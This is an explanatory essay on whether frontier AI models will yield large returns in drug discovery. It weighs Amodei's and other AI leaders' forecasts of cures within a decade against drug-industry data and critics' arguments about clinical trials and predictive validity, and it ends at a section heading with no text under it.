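# Whether frontier AI models will yield large returns in drug discovery and medical research, and what would count as evidence

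## How a medicine is made, and the ways AI enters the process

Drug development turns an idea about a disease into a medicine doctors can prescribe. It commonly takes more than ten years, and roughly nine in ten of the drugs that enter human trials never reach the market. Computers have helped with parts of the work for decades. Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time, such as those behind Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini. The heads of the companies that build them now expect these models to help end cancer and other major diseases within about a decade. Many drug researchers and doctors answer that the hard parts of medicine are not the ones AI helps with. Judging between these views requires knowing the stages of drug development, how long each takes and where drugs fail.

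### From a disease to a candidate drug

Suppose a company is developing a drug for one form of lung cancer. It has to choose one form because "cancer" covers more than 200 diseases, according to Transformer, a publication about AI. In all of them cells multiply out of control, but the cells and the mutations behind the growth differ. A drug that works against one cancer therefore often fails against another, and its maker usually has to run separate trials for each.

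Drug development starts from a disease mechanism, an account of what goes wrong in the body. In a cancer, for example, a damaged gene might produce a protein that is stuck in its active state and keeps the cells dividing. Blocking that protein might stop the tumour, so the protein is a possible target. A target is the molecule in the body, usually a protein, that a drug is meant to act on. Researchers use patients' genetic data, experiments on cells and earlier papers to judge whether acting on the target would help patients and whether healthy tissue could cope without it. All the evidence at this stage is indirect, because the drug won't be tested in people until years later.

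This step has no standard length. *Building the Drug Discovery Engine of the Future with AI-Empowered Nodal Biology* (2026), by the Harvard physician and cell biologist Greka, describes one case. Greka's team traced one family's inherited kidney failure to a single wrong letter of DNA, but finding a target still took more than five years of laboratory work. The target was a "cargo receptor", a molecule that traps the faulty protein inside cells until the cells die.

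Once they have a target, chemists look for a binder, a molecule that attaches to it. They may test a large collection of existing compounds or design new ones on a computer, and the share that passes a stated laboratory test is the hit rate. Most drugs need to bind their target, but binding is not enough. Our lung cancer molecule must also reach the tumour, survive in the blood long enough to act, avoid harming the liver and heart, and be something a factory can make. Chemists alter and retest the molecule until one version looks good enough to develop further.

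That version is then tested in cell cultures and animals. Tests in mice with implanted tumours give some indication of whether it works, and toxicity studies in other animals help to set a first dose for humans. The company and the regulator then decide whether people may take it. Sertkaya, Beleche and colleagues (2024), in *Costs of Drug Development and Research and Development Intensity in the US*, estimate that this stage takes 31 months and that a drug has a 68% chance of passing it. They use the same two figures for every disease, so neither is specific to cancer.

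### Trials, review and use

In Phase I, researchers test what dose people can tolerate. The volunteers are healthy in many fields, but cancer drugs are often too toxic to give to healthy people, so the participants are usually patients who have run out of standard treatments. In Phase II, researchers look for signs of benefit in patients with the disease. They often rely on a surrogate endpoint, an early measurement such as tumour size that stands in for a later outcome such as survival. In Phase III, they try to confirm the benefit in a larger group, normally by assigning patients at random to the new drug or the best existing treatment. The regulator, which in the United States is the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), then reviews the full application and decides whether the company may sell the drug.

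The table below shows the averages Sertkaya and colleagues used for cancer drugs. The last column tracks 100 candidates from the start of animal testing.

| Stage | Length, months | Patients per trial | Chance of moving on | Left of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and animal tests | 31 | none | 68% | 68 |
| Phase I | 32 | 58 | 62% | 42 |
| Phase II | 40 | 137 | 27% | 11 |
| Phase III | 58 | 293 | 43% | 5 |
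| FDA review | 10 | none | 86% | 4 |

Phase II has the highest failure rate. It is usually the first serious test of whether the original idea about the disease was right, and about three in four cancer drugs that enter it fail. The regulator rejects few of the drugs submitted for approval.

Companies often begin one phase before the previous one has finished, so the lengths can't just be added together. The cancer figures come to about eleven years from the first animal tests to approval if each stage is counted from its start to the start of the next. Other counts are longer. The American biotechnology trade group BIO (2021) found an average of 10.5 years across all diseases from Phase I to approval, without counting the animal tests.

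After a drug is approved, companies run further studies (Phase IV), rare side effects come to light once many thousands of people take it, and doctors work out which patients benefit most and what to combine it with. This can take decades.

### Why the success rate is 7% or 14%

The most quoted success rates come from Biomedtracker, a commercial database of drug programmes. BIO used its 2011–2020 data to calculate that 7.9% of drugs entering Phase I would reach approval. *Why Are Clinical Development Success Rates Falling?* (Chancellor, 2024) updates the figures from the same database, covering almost 11,000 programmes in 2014–2023. Of the drugs entering each stage, 47.3% passed Phase I, 28.0% Phase II, 55.0% Phase III and 91.8% regulatory review. Multiplying these rates gives an overall success rate of 6.7%. For cancer drugs, the overall rate was 4.7%.

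Some of the decline reflects a change in how companies use Phase I. Before about 2010, more than three quarters of drugs passed this phase, which mostly tested safety. By 2021–2023, fewer than 40% did. Chancellor thinks the rate fell because companies now look for early signs of benefit in Phase I and drop weak drugs there, which is cheaper than dropping them later. If that were the only cause, the remaining drugs should do better in later phases, but they have done somewhat worse.

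Greka, however, puts the chance of approval at 13% and says it has not changed in decades. That is close to the 13.8% that Wong, Siah and Lo (2018) calculated from trials between 2000 and 2015 in *Estimation of clinical trial success rates and related parameters*. The gap comes largely from how successes are counted. When the records show a drug in Phase I and later in Phase III, but not in Phase II, Wong and colleagues infer that it passed Phase II and count that as a success. The more common method counts only the transitions that appear in the records, so it misses that success. Applied to the same data, the common method gives 6.9%.

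The success rate also depends on what is counted. A company may try one drug against eight cancers, and most databases treat that as eight programmes. When Wong and colleagues counted only each drug's lead indication, the disease for which its development was furthest along or most important, the overall success rate rose to 21.6%, and the rate for cancer rose from 3.4% to 11.4%.

A company whose drugs succeed 14% of the time has doubled the industry's success rate by one count and only matched it by another, so a claim that AI has improved the odds means little unless the reader knows which baseline it uses.

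*Need for NAMs* (Filipova, Boomgaarden and colleagues, 2026) pooled 32 papers on drug failure going back to 1963. On average, about 77% of failures had biological causes, mostly that the drug did not work well enough or was not safe. The rest had commercial, strategic or undisclosed reasons. The failure rate was about 90% in the 1960s, fell to about 80% in the 1980s and was back at 91% in the 2010s. The researchers, several of whom work for groups that promote or develop alternatives to animal testing, take these numbers as a sign that animal tests predict poorly. Groenen, a critic, proposed other explanations, including that many efficacy failures result from how trials are designed and run. The team's reply, *Six decades of evidence*, rejects that as unproven. Both sides accept that most drugs fail, but the reported reasons are too coarse to show how many failures came from a wrong target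 and how many from poor testing of a good one.

### What an approved drug costs

Published estimates of the cost of developing one new drug range from under $200 million to more than $4 billion, depending on the disease, the data and which costs are included. Sertkaya and colleagues estimated that companies spent an average of $172.7 million, in 2018 dollars, on each successful drug. Including the cost of failed drugs raised the average to $515.8 million. Adding the cost of capital, which is the return investors could have earned elsewhere while their money was tied up in development for ten years, raised it to $879.3 million. For cancer drugs, the corresponding figures were $85 million, $596 million and $1.2 billion.

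The adjustment for failure works by dividing what each stage costs by the chance that a drug at that stage reaches the market. Laboratory and animal tests on one cancer candidate cost about $7 million. Only 4.1% of such candidates end in an approval, so the industry spends around $170 million on these tests for every cancer drug that succeeds. The same sum for Phase III gives about $100 million, even though a single drug's Phase III trials cost five times as much as its animal tests. Cheap early work becomes expensive because so much of it goes into drugs that die later. (The $7 million is soft. It rests on a ratio of animal-testing to trial costs borrowed from an older study.)

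A few expensive drugs can also raise the average cost well above the median. In *Use of Clinical Trial Characteristics to Estimate Costs of New Drug Development*, Mulcahy, Rennane and colleagues (2025) estimated the cost of developing 38 drugs that the FDA approved in 2019. Including failures and the cost of capital, the mean was $1.31 billion and the median was $708 million. Leaving out just two drugs cut the mean to $950 million. Studies of the largest companies give higher figures, such as the $2.67 billion per late-stage drug in 2025 reported in Deloitte's *A long view of pharmaceutical R&D productivity*. Some of the best-known estimates rest on confidential company data that outsiders cannot check.

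### Eroom's law

The number of new drugs approved per inflation-adjusted dollar of research spending fell for decades, a decline that Jack Scannell and colleagues named Eroom's law in 2012. "Eroom" is "Moore" backwards, after Moore's law, the steady exponential improvement of computer chips. Some years later, Scannell's *Eroom's Law and the decline in the productivity of biopharmaceutical R&D* put the fall at roughly a hundredfold between 1950 and 2010, or a halving about every nine years.

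Over the same sixty years, DNA sequencing, automated compound screening, protein structure imaging and computational chemistry all became far cheaper or faster, some by many orders of magnitude. The industry adopted these tools widely but still got fewer drugs for its money. Anyone who expects a new research tool to transform medicine has to explain why it would succeed when these tools didn't reverse the decline.

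Scannell considers the decline well established but its causes much less certain. One cause is the success of older drugs. When a patent expires, the drug becomes cheap and works as well as before, and any new drug must beat it. Generic drugs rose from about a third of American prescriptions in 1994 to more than 90% today. Investment therefore moves towards diseases that have resisted treatment, such as advanced Alzheimer's disease and many solid cancers.

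For those diseases the laboratory models tend to have low predictive validity: results in a dish, a mouse or a computer are poor predictors of results in patients. Good models led quickly to good drugs, the drugs became generics, and nobody needed the models any more, so the bad models were the ones that stayed in use. Scannell also points to methods that researchers have rightly given up. In the 1950s and 1960s doctors tried new compounds on patients with a freedom that would horrify people now, and this may have been very productive.

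The fall stopped around 2010, and approvals have since roughly doubled from the earlier 20 to 30 a year. The FDA approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, against an average of 38 a year since 2007. This recovery is small compared with the earlier decline, and each newer drug tends to suit fewer patients. Half of the 2025 approvals were for rare diseases, where a known genetic fault often makes it easier to pick a target and build a model that predicts well.

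### Knowledge, health and profit

Eroom's law is about drug approvals, which are only one kind of return from research. "Large returns" may also mean more knowledge (such as a new mechanism or the structure of a protein), more health (measured in lives saved or healthy years gained), or profit, which is what investors usually mean.

Different measures of return can move in opposite directions. Over sixty years, better instruments greatly increased biological knowledge while drug approvals per dollar fell. When a patent expires, health benefits but the company that held it loses out. Profit can also recover because of very few products. Deloitte put the return on research spending at 7.0% in 2025, or 2.9% without the GLP-1 drugs for diabetes and obesity. Even a higher success rate may not mean progress, because, as Chancellor observes, a company that took on only safe projects would end up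 making close copies of existing drugs.

Gains in health are the hardest to measure, because diagnosis, surgery and the use of older drugs are changing while new drugs arrive. Scannell doubts that anyone can count the healthy years gained with much precision. But a promise to end cancer is a promise about health, so a new protein structure or a profitable licence is only indirect evidence that it will be kept.

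### What "AI" refers to

The oldest kind of drug-discovery software now called AI is physics-based simulation. A program takes the positions of the atoms in a target and in a candidate molecule, calculates the forces between them and estimates how tightly the two will bind. Careful calculations are slow, so companies combine them with machine learning, which uses finished calculations and laboratory measurements to predict which of several million molecules are worth simulating in full.

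A specialised model is an AI model built for one scientific task. The best-known example is Google DeepMind's AlphaFold, which predicts the shape into which a protein folds from its sequence of amino acids. The problem suited machine learning unusually well. Laboratories had spent decades depositing measured structures in a standard format in a public archive, the Protein Data Bank. The desired output was also clear, and researchers already had ways to check predictions. DeepMind released predicted structures for human proteins in 2021 and later for more than 200 million proteins, and the work earned a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. AlphaFold 3, released in 2024, also predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and drug-like molecules. For the lung cancer drug, it could show chemists the pocket in the target protein where a molecule might sit. It does not predict whether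 blocking that protein would help a patient, and no archive of measured answers exists for that question.

Frontier models are general-purpose systems that take in papers, data and instructions, reason about them in text, and write and run code. Because they write code, they can operate the other kinds of software. Given the lung cancer target, a frontier model could search the literature, run AlphaFold, pass the structure to a simulation and rank the molecules for a chemist. Everyday use is more modest. OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) estimates that about 200,000 people a week use ChatGPT for advanced work in the life sciences, and that about 75% of them use it to find, summarise and compare papers, while roughly a quarter use it for analysis.

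People can easily credit one kind of software with another's achievements, because both are called AI and sometimes come from the same company. Google DeepMind, for example, builds both AlphaFold and Gemini. Companies also argue for AI as a whole. OpenAI's case for AI in the life sciences presents AlphaFold and robotic laboratories alongside stories of ChatGPT users, although success at predicting protein shapes is weak evidence of what a language model can do. Scannell makes a related complaint that older disciplines, such as computational chemistry and biostatistics, served drug research for decades and are now labelled AI.

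People can also credit AI with the wrong step of the work. In Greka's kidney project, researchers found the target through laboratory work, and AlphaFold then helped the team design a molecule for it unusually quickly. The molecule counts as an AI-derived drug, which usually means a candidate whose target, molecule or both were chosen with substantial help from AI of any kind. Someone who saw only that label might well assume that AI had worked out the biology of the disease.

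A typical cancer drug takes about eleven years to go from animal tests to approval, so one approved in 2026 was already being tested in animals around 2015, long before any frontier model could have contributed to its design. Machine learning did play a part in developing a Moderna cancer vaccine, Transformer reported, but the vaccine had entered human trials before ChatGPT was released. Some technology enthusiasts nonetheless greeted news of the vaccine in 2026 as proof that AI now discovers such vaccines.

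## The case for large returns within a decade

The best-known proponents of the case for large returns base it on a forecast rather than on existing drugs. They expect AI systems far more capable than today's to take over most of the work biologists do, and they think biology will then move several times faster than it ever has. Dario Amodei's essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, from October 2024, presents the argument most fully. Amodei is the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops Claude, and did laboratory research on proteins before working on AI.

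### The compressed century

Amodei's forecast covers the five to ten years after "powerful AI" arrives. He uses the term for a system with the abilities of top scientists, running in so many copies that he calls it a "country of geniuses in a datacenter". In 2024 he thought it could arrive as early as 2026 but might take much longer.

Amodei then asks how much extra intelligence would help, given that other factors also limit progress in biology. Cells take days or weeks to grow, animal experiments take months, and human studies take years. Clean data are scarce, and so many processes in the body interact that it is hard to isolate the effect of any one. For these reasons, he doesn't expect even a superintelligent system to transform medicine in days.

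He also rejects the view, common among biologists, that AI can analyse data but can't produce better data. He has in mind a "virtual biologist" that chooses experiments, directs laboratory robots or human staff, and invents new instruments. He writes that the misunderstanding he meets most often is that he is describing a tool for data analysis.

Amodei estimates that biologists make about one major discovery a year, often a new way to measure or alter living things, and that these discoveries drive more than half of all progress in the field. CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that researchers turned into a tool for editing genes, is one example. He thinks such discoveries could come at least ten times as fast if there were many more talented researchers. The same few people tend to make them, which suggests skill more than luck. Many could have come earlier. Biologists had known of CRISPR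 in bacteria since the 1980s, but it took another 25 years for anyone to see that it could be used for general gene editing. Successful projects have often been small and poorly funded, so money alone doesn't explain them. Most of the discoveries also don't depend on one another, so a large number of AI researchers could pursue them at once.

Five to ten years of research at ten times the usual rate would produce 50 to 100 years of progress, which Amodei calls the "compressed 21st century". He is very sceptical that a century of progress could fit into a single year, because some experiments have to wait for the results of others and most need several attempts.

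Amodei offers all this as educated guesswork, and some of his evidence can be read another way. He mentions the inventor of mRNA vaccines, whose work went without support for years. The inventor already had the idea but lacked backing from other scientists. A "country of geniuses" would have helped only if it could run the experiments itself or persuade funders to pay for them.

The tenfold figure also depends on Amodei's assumption that everything else in biology and medicine mostly follows from the big discoveries. If those discoveries account for only half of all progress and AI speeds up nothing else, the overall rate rises to 5.5 times the present one (half of ten plus half of one), and a decade yields 55 years of progress instead of 100. Even if the rest does follow, it may follow slowly. By OpenAI's account, Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier demonstrated CRISPR gene editing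 in 2012, and the first treatment based on it won American approval in late 2023, even though it was for sickle cell disease, which has a single, well-known genetic cause.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. The average cancer drug adds a few months of life, and a company needs a large trial to tell such a small benefit from chance. The number of patients required falls roughly with the square of the effect, so a drug that works three times as well needs about a ninth as many. Strong drugs can also qualify for faster approval. The mRNA vaccines for COVID took nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He allows about a year for each new drug and a few attempts at each problem, and he hopes better laboratory models will reduce the number of attempts.

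In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), Amodei said he expected AI to bring more drug candidates into trials, with larger effects and fewer safety problems. He expected some to treat diseases that no drug has treated successfully, and some to be entirely new kinds of therapy. He urged drug regulators to prepare for this, but qualified his advice with "if my predictions about AI are correct".

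### Hassabis, Altman and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has made the broadest promise. He has argued that AI could cut drug discovery from a decade to a few weeks, and has spoken of a possible "end of disease", with cures for all illnesses within the next ten years, Shrivastav reported in *AI To End Cancer, Alzheimer's & Heart Disease?*. He points to AlphaFold as a sign of what AI can do for science. These two forecasts are very different, because finding a molecule in weeks would shorten the stage before animal tests, but a typical cancer drug still takes about eleven years from there to approval.

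Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has been vaguer. In a September 2025 blog post quoted by Transformer, he wrote that "maybe" ten gigawatts of computing power would let AI work out how to cure cancer. He did not say in that sentence how the computing power would lead to a cure. AI data centres worldwide already draw an estimated 30 gigawatts for all uses of AI. In early November 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said he expects significant strides in biology and the treatment of disease within 12 to 18 months, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei uses IPO pitch to promise AI will eliminate cancer* (2026). That period ends in spring 2028, but Brockman did not define "significant".

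OpenAI's April 2026 paper on the life sciences sets no date for cures. Its central argument is that science has become too specialised. As knowledge accumulates, each generation of researchers has to train for longer and knows a narrower field. Biomedicine now has more than 20 fields, each with its own journals and vocabulary. The philosopher Elijah Millgram calls the result the "Great Endarkenment", in which specialists can no longer judge the reasoning of people in neighbouring fields, so nobody sees enough of the whole. OpenAI links this to a finding by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues that American research productivity has fallen 41-fold since the 1930s.

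A language model trained on the literature of every field could explain work in one field to specialists in another. One of OpenAI's examples is Junevity, a company of about fifteen people developing a diabetes treatment. Its staff come from fields that overlap little, such as toxicology, regulation and the search for drug targets, and they use AI to follow one another's work without taking every question to a specialist.

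The history of CRISPR fits this idea rather well. Researchers who studied bacteria knew of a mechanism that could have been used to edit genes, but for 25 years nobody made the connection. A system trained on the literature of both fields could plausibly make connections like this. Still, most of OpenAI's evidence about language models consists of stories from satisfied users. Specialisation is also only one possible reason for the fall in drug productivity. Scannell's explanation was that new drugs have to beat effective older ones and that the remaining diseases have poor laboratory models, and connecting fields would not remove either problem.

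OpenAI also concedes that clinical trials are the longest, costliest and most failure-prone part of the process, and warns that gains from AI will stall unless the United States builds more capacity to test what the models produce. It cites an estimated saving of a little over 20% for faster trials.

### How the claim changed between 2024 and 2026

Amodei's 2024 essay made the whole timetable depend on powerful AI arriving first and set a separate goal for each group of diseases, as EconoTimes' *Amodei Says AI Could Make Four Diseases Less Intractable* (2026) noted. McCarty's *Levers for Biological Progress* summarised the goals as preventing or treating nearly all infectious and inherited diseases and eliminating most cancers. In January 2026, Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* described the earlier essay mildly, as suggesting that AI could contribute to enormous advances in biology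 and other areas.

On 15 August 2026 he wrote, in social media posts that Transformer quoted, that the promise to cure cancer had become "more a cliche than it is inspiring" and that most people found it deceptive. He said the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that "we haven't yet delivered on our big promises to benefit the world". He proposed "actually curing cancer" as the remedy.

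When Anthropic filed to sell shares to the public on 26 October, it included a letter from its seven co-founders, which *Anthropic is not pitching Normal Technology* (Turner, 2026) quotes at length. The founders wrote that AI "will profoundly accelerate" progress in biology and medicine, "potentially curing" cancer, Alzheimer's disease, heart disease, rare genetic diseases and the major infectious diseases. They were confident about the acceleration but presented the cures only as possible, and they gave no date for either in that passage.

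Two weeks later, Amodei barely hedged. In a video for investors that Anthropic released on 10 November, he said mental illness, cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's would all be "relics of the past in, I think, less than a decade" (Constantin, 2026, *Can AI cure cancer?*). He added that "if we do this right" humanity could create "an age of miracles".

The video also changed the list of diseases. It left out rare genetic diseases and infections, which the founders had named. These often have a single known cause, such as a faulty gene or a microbe, so researchers know where to start. The video added mental illness, whose causes are much less clear.

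The predicted date moved less than it seems. In June 2026 Amodei thought that one or two more years of progress at the current pace would probably produce powerful AI. Adding the essay's five to ten years gives a date between about 2032 and 2038. "Less than a decade" from November 2026 means before the end of 2036, which fits that range but excludes its last years. The essay's five to ten years start only once a much stronger system exists, a condition that viewers of the famous clip did not hear.

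### The replies of November 2026

Constantin reports that Karl Lauterbach, a physician and former German health minister, replied that curing cancer, Alzheimer's and mental illness within ten years is impossible. The new prophecy sounds hollow to scientists, according to *Amodei (Anthropic) promete que la IA curará el cáncer* (2026) in the Spanish medical publication Redacción Médica.

*Eli Lilly CEO becomes latest to push back* (Marcus, 2026) collects many of the replies that doctors and biotechnology executives posted online. Gary Marcus is a long-standing critic of AI companies and picked the replies to make a point, but several came from people who think well of AI. The cardiologist Eric Topol wrote that "curing all these diseases in the next 10 years is impossible", but said in the same post that he was very optimistic about what AI could do for health. He also considers himself a "superfan"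 of Hassabis, one of the people making these promises, according to The Information's *Why Scientists See AI Leaders as False Prophets*.

Dave Ricks, who runs the drug company Eli Lilly, thought the forecast unlikely because the map of biology is "still largely a blank page" and because getting proof from randomised trials in people is the slowest part of the work. He expects "steady and incremental" progress. Rod Wong, a physician who calls himself an AI bull, expects development times to get a lot shorter but said nobody may skip steps such as mouse experiments, manufacturing and meetings with the FDA. Nicolas Kirchuk, the head of a cancer-drug company, pointed out that a drug entering trials now will reach patients in the 2030s. He thought a more realistic aim was to turn advanced cancer into a chronic disease that people live with, like HIV.

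Most of these critics accept that AI will help, but they object to the date and to the word "relics". The record of the last few decades supports them on the date. However, that record is made up mostly of drugs with small effects, and Amodei argues that future drugs will be different. Quoting average trial lengths doesn't answer him unless the critic also has a reason to think that AI won't find drugs with large effects. Ricks comes closest to giving one in his remark about the blank page.

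### Judging future systems by present ones

Jeff Leiden, executive chairman of Vertex Pharmaceuticals, called the optimists' projections "complete BS". Shrivastav reports that Leiden said Vertex had evaluated about 50 AI firms tasked with analysing 10,000 compounds, and that none had independently produced a viable drug.

An optimist would reply that this is a test of old software. Amodei has complained for years that people who look only at what AI can do today mistake it for an ordinary technology, and his complaint has some basis. By his account, models that could hardly write a coherent line of code four years earlier now do most of the programming at the big AI companies, so anyone who had judged them by their first programs would have been badly wrong.

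In Transformer, a former neuroscience student imagines an enthusiast who replies that billions of superintelligences will design better experiments, need fewer measurements and simulate whatever they can't measure. The writer grants that extra intelligence would solve many problems in biology. But AlphaFold learned from structures that generations of biologists had measured. No model, however capable, can learn the full course of most diseases in the same way, because nobody has recorded it inside a living body.

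Amodei would say that AI will help make those measurements, which is the purpose of his virtual biologist. So the two sides disagree about how fast people or machines can collect new facts about sick people, and progress in AI alone cannot settle that. If forecasters dismiss every failure of present systems by appealing to future models, they can't give much weight to present successes either.

### The analogy with mathematics

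Progress in mathematics is the best reason to trust the trend. A few years ago language models made mistakes in school arithmetic, and many people doubted that they could reason at all. In July 2025 systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading contest for school pupils, and AI has since solved research problems that had been open for decades. Optimists can fairly say that a shortage of intelligence had limited progress in mathematics, that AI supplied what was missing, and that experts who judged AI by earlier models failed to foresee this. If the same shortage limits biology, AI may bring similar progress there.

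A mathematical proof written in a formal language can be checked at once, because a computer program can confirm every step without any experiment. A wrong attempt takes little computing time, so a model can make thousands of them and learn from each. In cancer research the comparable check is a Phase II trial. Most drugs fail it, and each failure takes more than three years to show up, so nobody can learn by trial and error as fast as a computer can in mathematics.

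A mathematician also starts with everything needed, because a proof follows by logic alone from axioms and theorems that are already written down. But no one can deduce from published research whether blocking a certain protein will shrink a tumour in people. Even Amodei allows that some things "can't be deduced logically" and take a minimum number of experiments to learn.

The analogy is still useful, because some parts of drug research resemble mathematics more than others. Predicting protein structures, AlphaFold's task, was one of them, and a laboratory can find out fairly quickly whether a molecule binds to its target. AI may well improve as fast as it did in mathematics where checks are quick and cheap, but the check that matters most to patients, whether a drug helps them, is the slowest.

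### Who gains from the promise

Anthropic made the video to sell shares. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the company has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing, and an investor who expects the end of cancer will pay more for shares than one who expects better office software. Rami Elghandour, a biotechnology executive, said making such a claim in a pitch to investors reeks "of desperation" (TechSpot).

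Anthropic also has a more direct stake in medicine. Reuters' *Anthropic Quietly Sets Up Biology Lab As It Ramps AI Drug Program* (2026) describes the company's own laboratory and drug programme. Google's parent company has Isomorphic Labs, which designs drugs and grew out of DeepMind, and OpenAI sells its models to the researchers whose work its paper praises.

These interests are a reason to check what the companies count as success. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, wrote in the company's *2026 Public Benefit Report* that the benefits of AI are "already starting to arrive". Her examples include new protein binders, an early step in drug design, and a situation report on an Ebola outbreak that the World Health Organization's Africa office now produces in under an hour instead of up to a day. The faster report may matter a great deal to the people fighting the outbreak, but it is not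 a cure.

These interests don't make the argument wrong. Dario Amodei made it in detail two years before the share sale, and he has personal reasons to care about the subject. He said in an interview reported by Fortune (2025) that his father died in 2006 of an illness whose cure rate rose from 50% to roughly 95% within the next three or four years. The critics have interests too. Ricks and Leiden lead companies that have spent decades and many billions of dollars on the existing way of making drugs, and an outsider who could do it ten times faster would threaten those companies.

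The founders acknowledged the problem in a passage of their letter that Turner quotes, writing that a for-profit company has incentives "to some degree in tension" with spreading the benefits of AI and guarding against its harms. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) presents the company's status as a public benefit corporation as part of its answer, because that status requires it to weigh the long-term benefit of humanity against its shareholders' profits. This duty affects how the directors run the company, but it doesn't make their forecasts more accurate.

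### What has to be true

For the forecast in the video to come true, powerful AI has to arrive within the next few years. Progress in biology has to be limited mainly by a lack of good ideas, and only secondarily by a lack of measurements from patients. The AI has to get real experiments done, through robots or human staff, fast enough to increase the rate of major discoveries about tenfold. The resulting treatments have to work so well that short trials are enough to prove it, for most types of cancer as well as for Alzheimer's, heart disease and mental illness.

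The schedule is tight even if the science goes well. Amodei estimates that trials and regulatory review usually take seven to eight years, so a drug approved by November 2036 would have to enter trials by late 2028 or late 2029. He expects powerful AI at about the same time, which would leave almost no time to discover the drug. If trials and review took only one year for a very effective drug, as he hopes, researchers could keep looking until 2035. If AI finds the drugs but trials take as long as usual, there would be many promising candidates in the mid-2030s but few cures.

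## The case that knowledge of human disease is the limit

Many drug developers object to more than the date in Amodei's forecast. They think AI could supply many excellent molecules and still cure few diseases, because researchers don't know which molecules to make. "We have no idea what we're doing," said Roger Perlmutter, the former head of research at Merck, whom the biotechnology newsletter Timmerman Report quotes. "It's a bloody miracle if you ever make a drug that works." *Drug giant's CEO cools the enthusiasm* (Kahan, 2026), an article on the Israeli news site ynet, reports that Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, said we understand only about 5% of what happens in the human body. Nobody could check that figure without knowing how much there is to understand. But Narasimhan also sits on Anthropic's board, so he is unlikely to be hostile to AI.

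### Looking where the data are

The drug researchers make their case at length in a 2026 Perspective article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*. Andreas Bender led the team, which included Scannell and David Shaywitz, who once worked in experimental medicine at Merck. Shaywitz (2026) sets out the argument in *AI in Drug R&D*. The economist Robert Solow once remarked that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and the team asks why the same is true of AI in the drug industry. They call the evidence of clinically relevant impact "disappointingly limited".

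Shaywitz writes that AI tends to do well when there are enough relevant observations, a goal clear enough to optimise, and fast, inexpensive and trustworthy feedback. Protein structure prediction met all of these conditions, and the search for binders, molecules that attach to a chosen target, comes fairly close to meeting them. Much of the AI work in drug discovery has therefore gone into finding binders. The team compares this to looking for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is better there. It estimates from its own modelling that better odds of success in Phase II trials would be worth more.

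Two public databases, ChEMBL and PubChem, already contain more than a million molecules known to act on some biological target, while the drugs on the market number only in the thousands. If AI doubled the number of known active molecules, the number of drugs might barely increase.

Biological measurements also depend heavily on their setting. A result from one cell type at one concentration may reveal little about another cell type, let alone a patient. Two laboratories can run seemingly identical experiments, with the same cells and dose, and get materially different results because of a detail that seemed incidental. A company that pools thousands of such results to train a model may be mixing measurements of different things. More careful technique won't necessarily solve the problem, because a laboratory can measure a poor stand-in for the disease very precisely. This is one reason the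 team wants companies to judge a model by the decisions it changes in real projects.

### Why a better test can beat a bigger search

In *When Quality Beats Quantity*, Scannell and Bosley (2016) calculated how much a poor stand-in for patients harms drug discovery. They treat drug discovery as using an imperfect score to pick from a large pool of candidates. The score might come from a cell culture, a mouse or an expert chemist's gut feeling. Each candidate's true value is how well it would do in patients, and predictive validity is the correlation between score and true value. At 1, the score ranks the candidates in order of true value, and at 0 the ranking is no better than chance. In the main version of the model, scores and true values both follow bell curves.

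Suppose one candidate in a hundred would work in patients, and a company tests a batch and takes only the top scorer into trials. The table shows roughly how often that candidate would work under the model's assumptions.

| Candidates tested | Correlation 0.3 | Correlation 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 8% |
| 1,000 | 8% | 13% |
| 10,000 | 11% | 20% |
| 100,000 | 15% | 27% |

A company that screens 1,000 drug candidates using a test with a correlation of 0.3 picks a working drug 8% of the time. Screening 10,000 candidates raises that to 11%. Screening 1,000 with a better test, at a correlation of 0.4, gives 13%. To reach 13% with the original test, the company would have to screen about 45,000.

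Testing more drug candidates raises the top score very slowly. The best of 1,000 candidates typically scores 3.2 standard deviations above the average and the best of 100,000 about 4.4, so testing a hundred times as many raises the top score by about 35%. A candidate's expected performance in patients is its score multiplied by the correlation between scores and performance in patients. Raising that correlation from 0.3 to 0.4 increases expected performance by a third for any number of candidates, nearly the same gain as going from 1,000 candidates to 100,000.

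Scannell and Bosley found that when successes are rare, a change of 0.1 in the correlation can offset a tenfold or even hundredfold change in the number of candidates tested. The size of the offset depends on the starting point. In the example above, raising the correlation from 0.6 to 0.7 helps slightly less than testing ten times as many candidates.

They use this to explain Eroom's law. During the 1980s and 1990s, the number of drug-like molecules a chemist could make in a year rose perhaps 800-fold. If laboratory models of disease became slightly less valid over the same decades, much of that gain would have disappeared. This hypothesis is hard to check because researchers almost never measure how well a model's results correlate with results in patients.

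Drug companies usually measure how well each test predicts the next one. If a cell test predicts mouse results very accurately, everyone involved will consider it a success. But if those mouse results are a poor guide to what happens in people, the test doesn't help the company choose better drugs. An AI model trained to predict the cell test's results has the same problem, one step further removed from patients. Shaywitz reports Scannell's remark that feeding AI data from poor biological models only increases the number of wrong answers per second.

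The model is more favorable to AI than Scannell's remark, since it implies that any AI that could raise predictive validity even slightly would be very valuable. But it leaves out the cost of raising validity. A company can buy more testing, but nobody knows what a gain of 0.1 in validity would cost, or whether the real tests for a given disease stand at 0.3 or 0.6.

Scannell and Bosley also leave aside how to start with a better pool of candidates, which is what AI design is supposed to provide. If one candidate in twenty worked instead of one in a hundred, the company that tests 1,000 at a correlation of 0.3 would succeed about 24% of the time instead of 8%. But a pool of molecules that all bind well to the wrong target contains no working drugs, so improving the pool that much takes knowledge of which targets drive the disease.

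### Keys for the wrong locks

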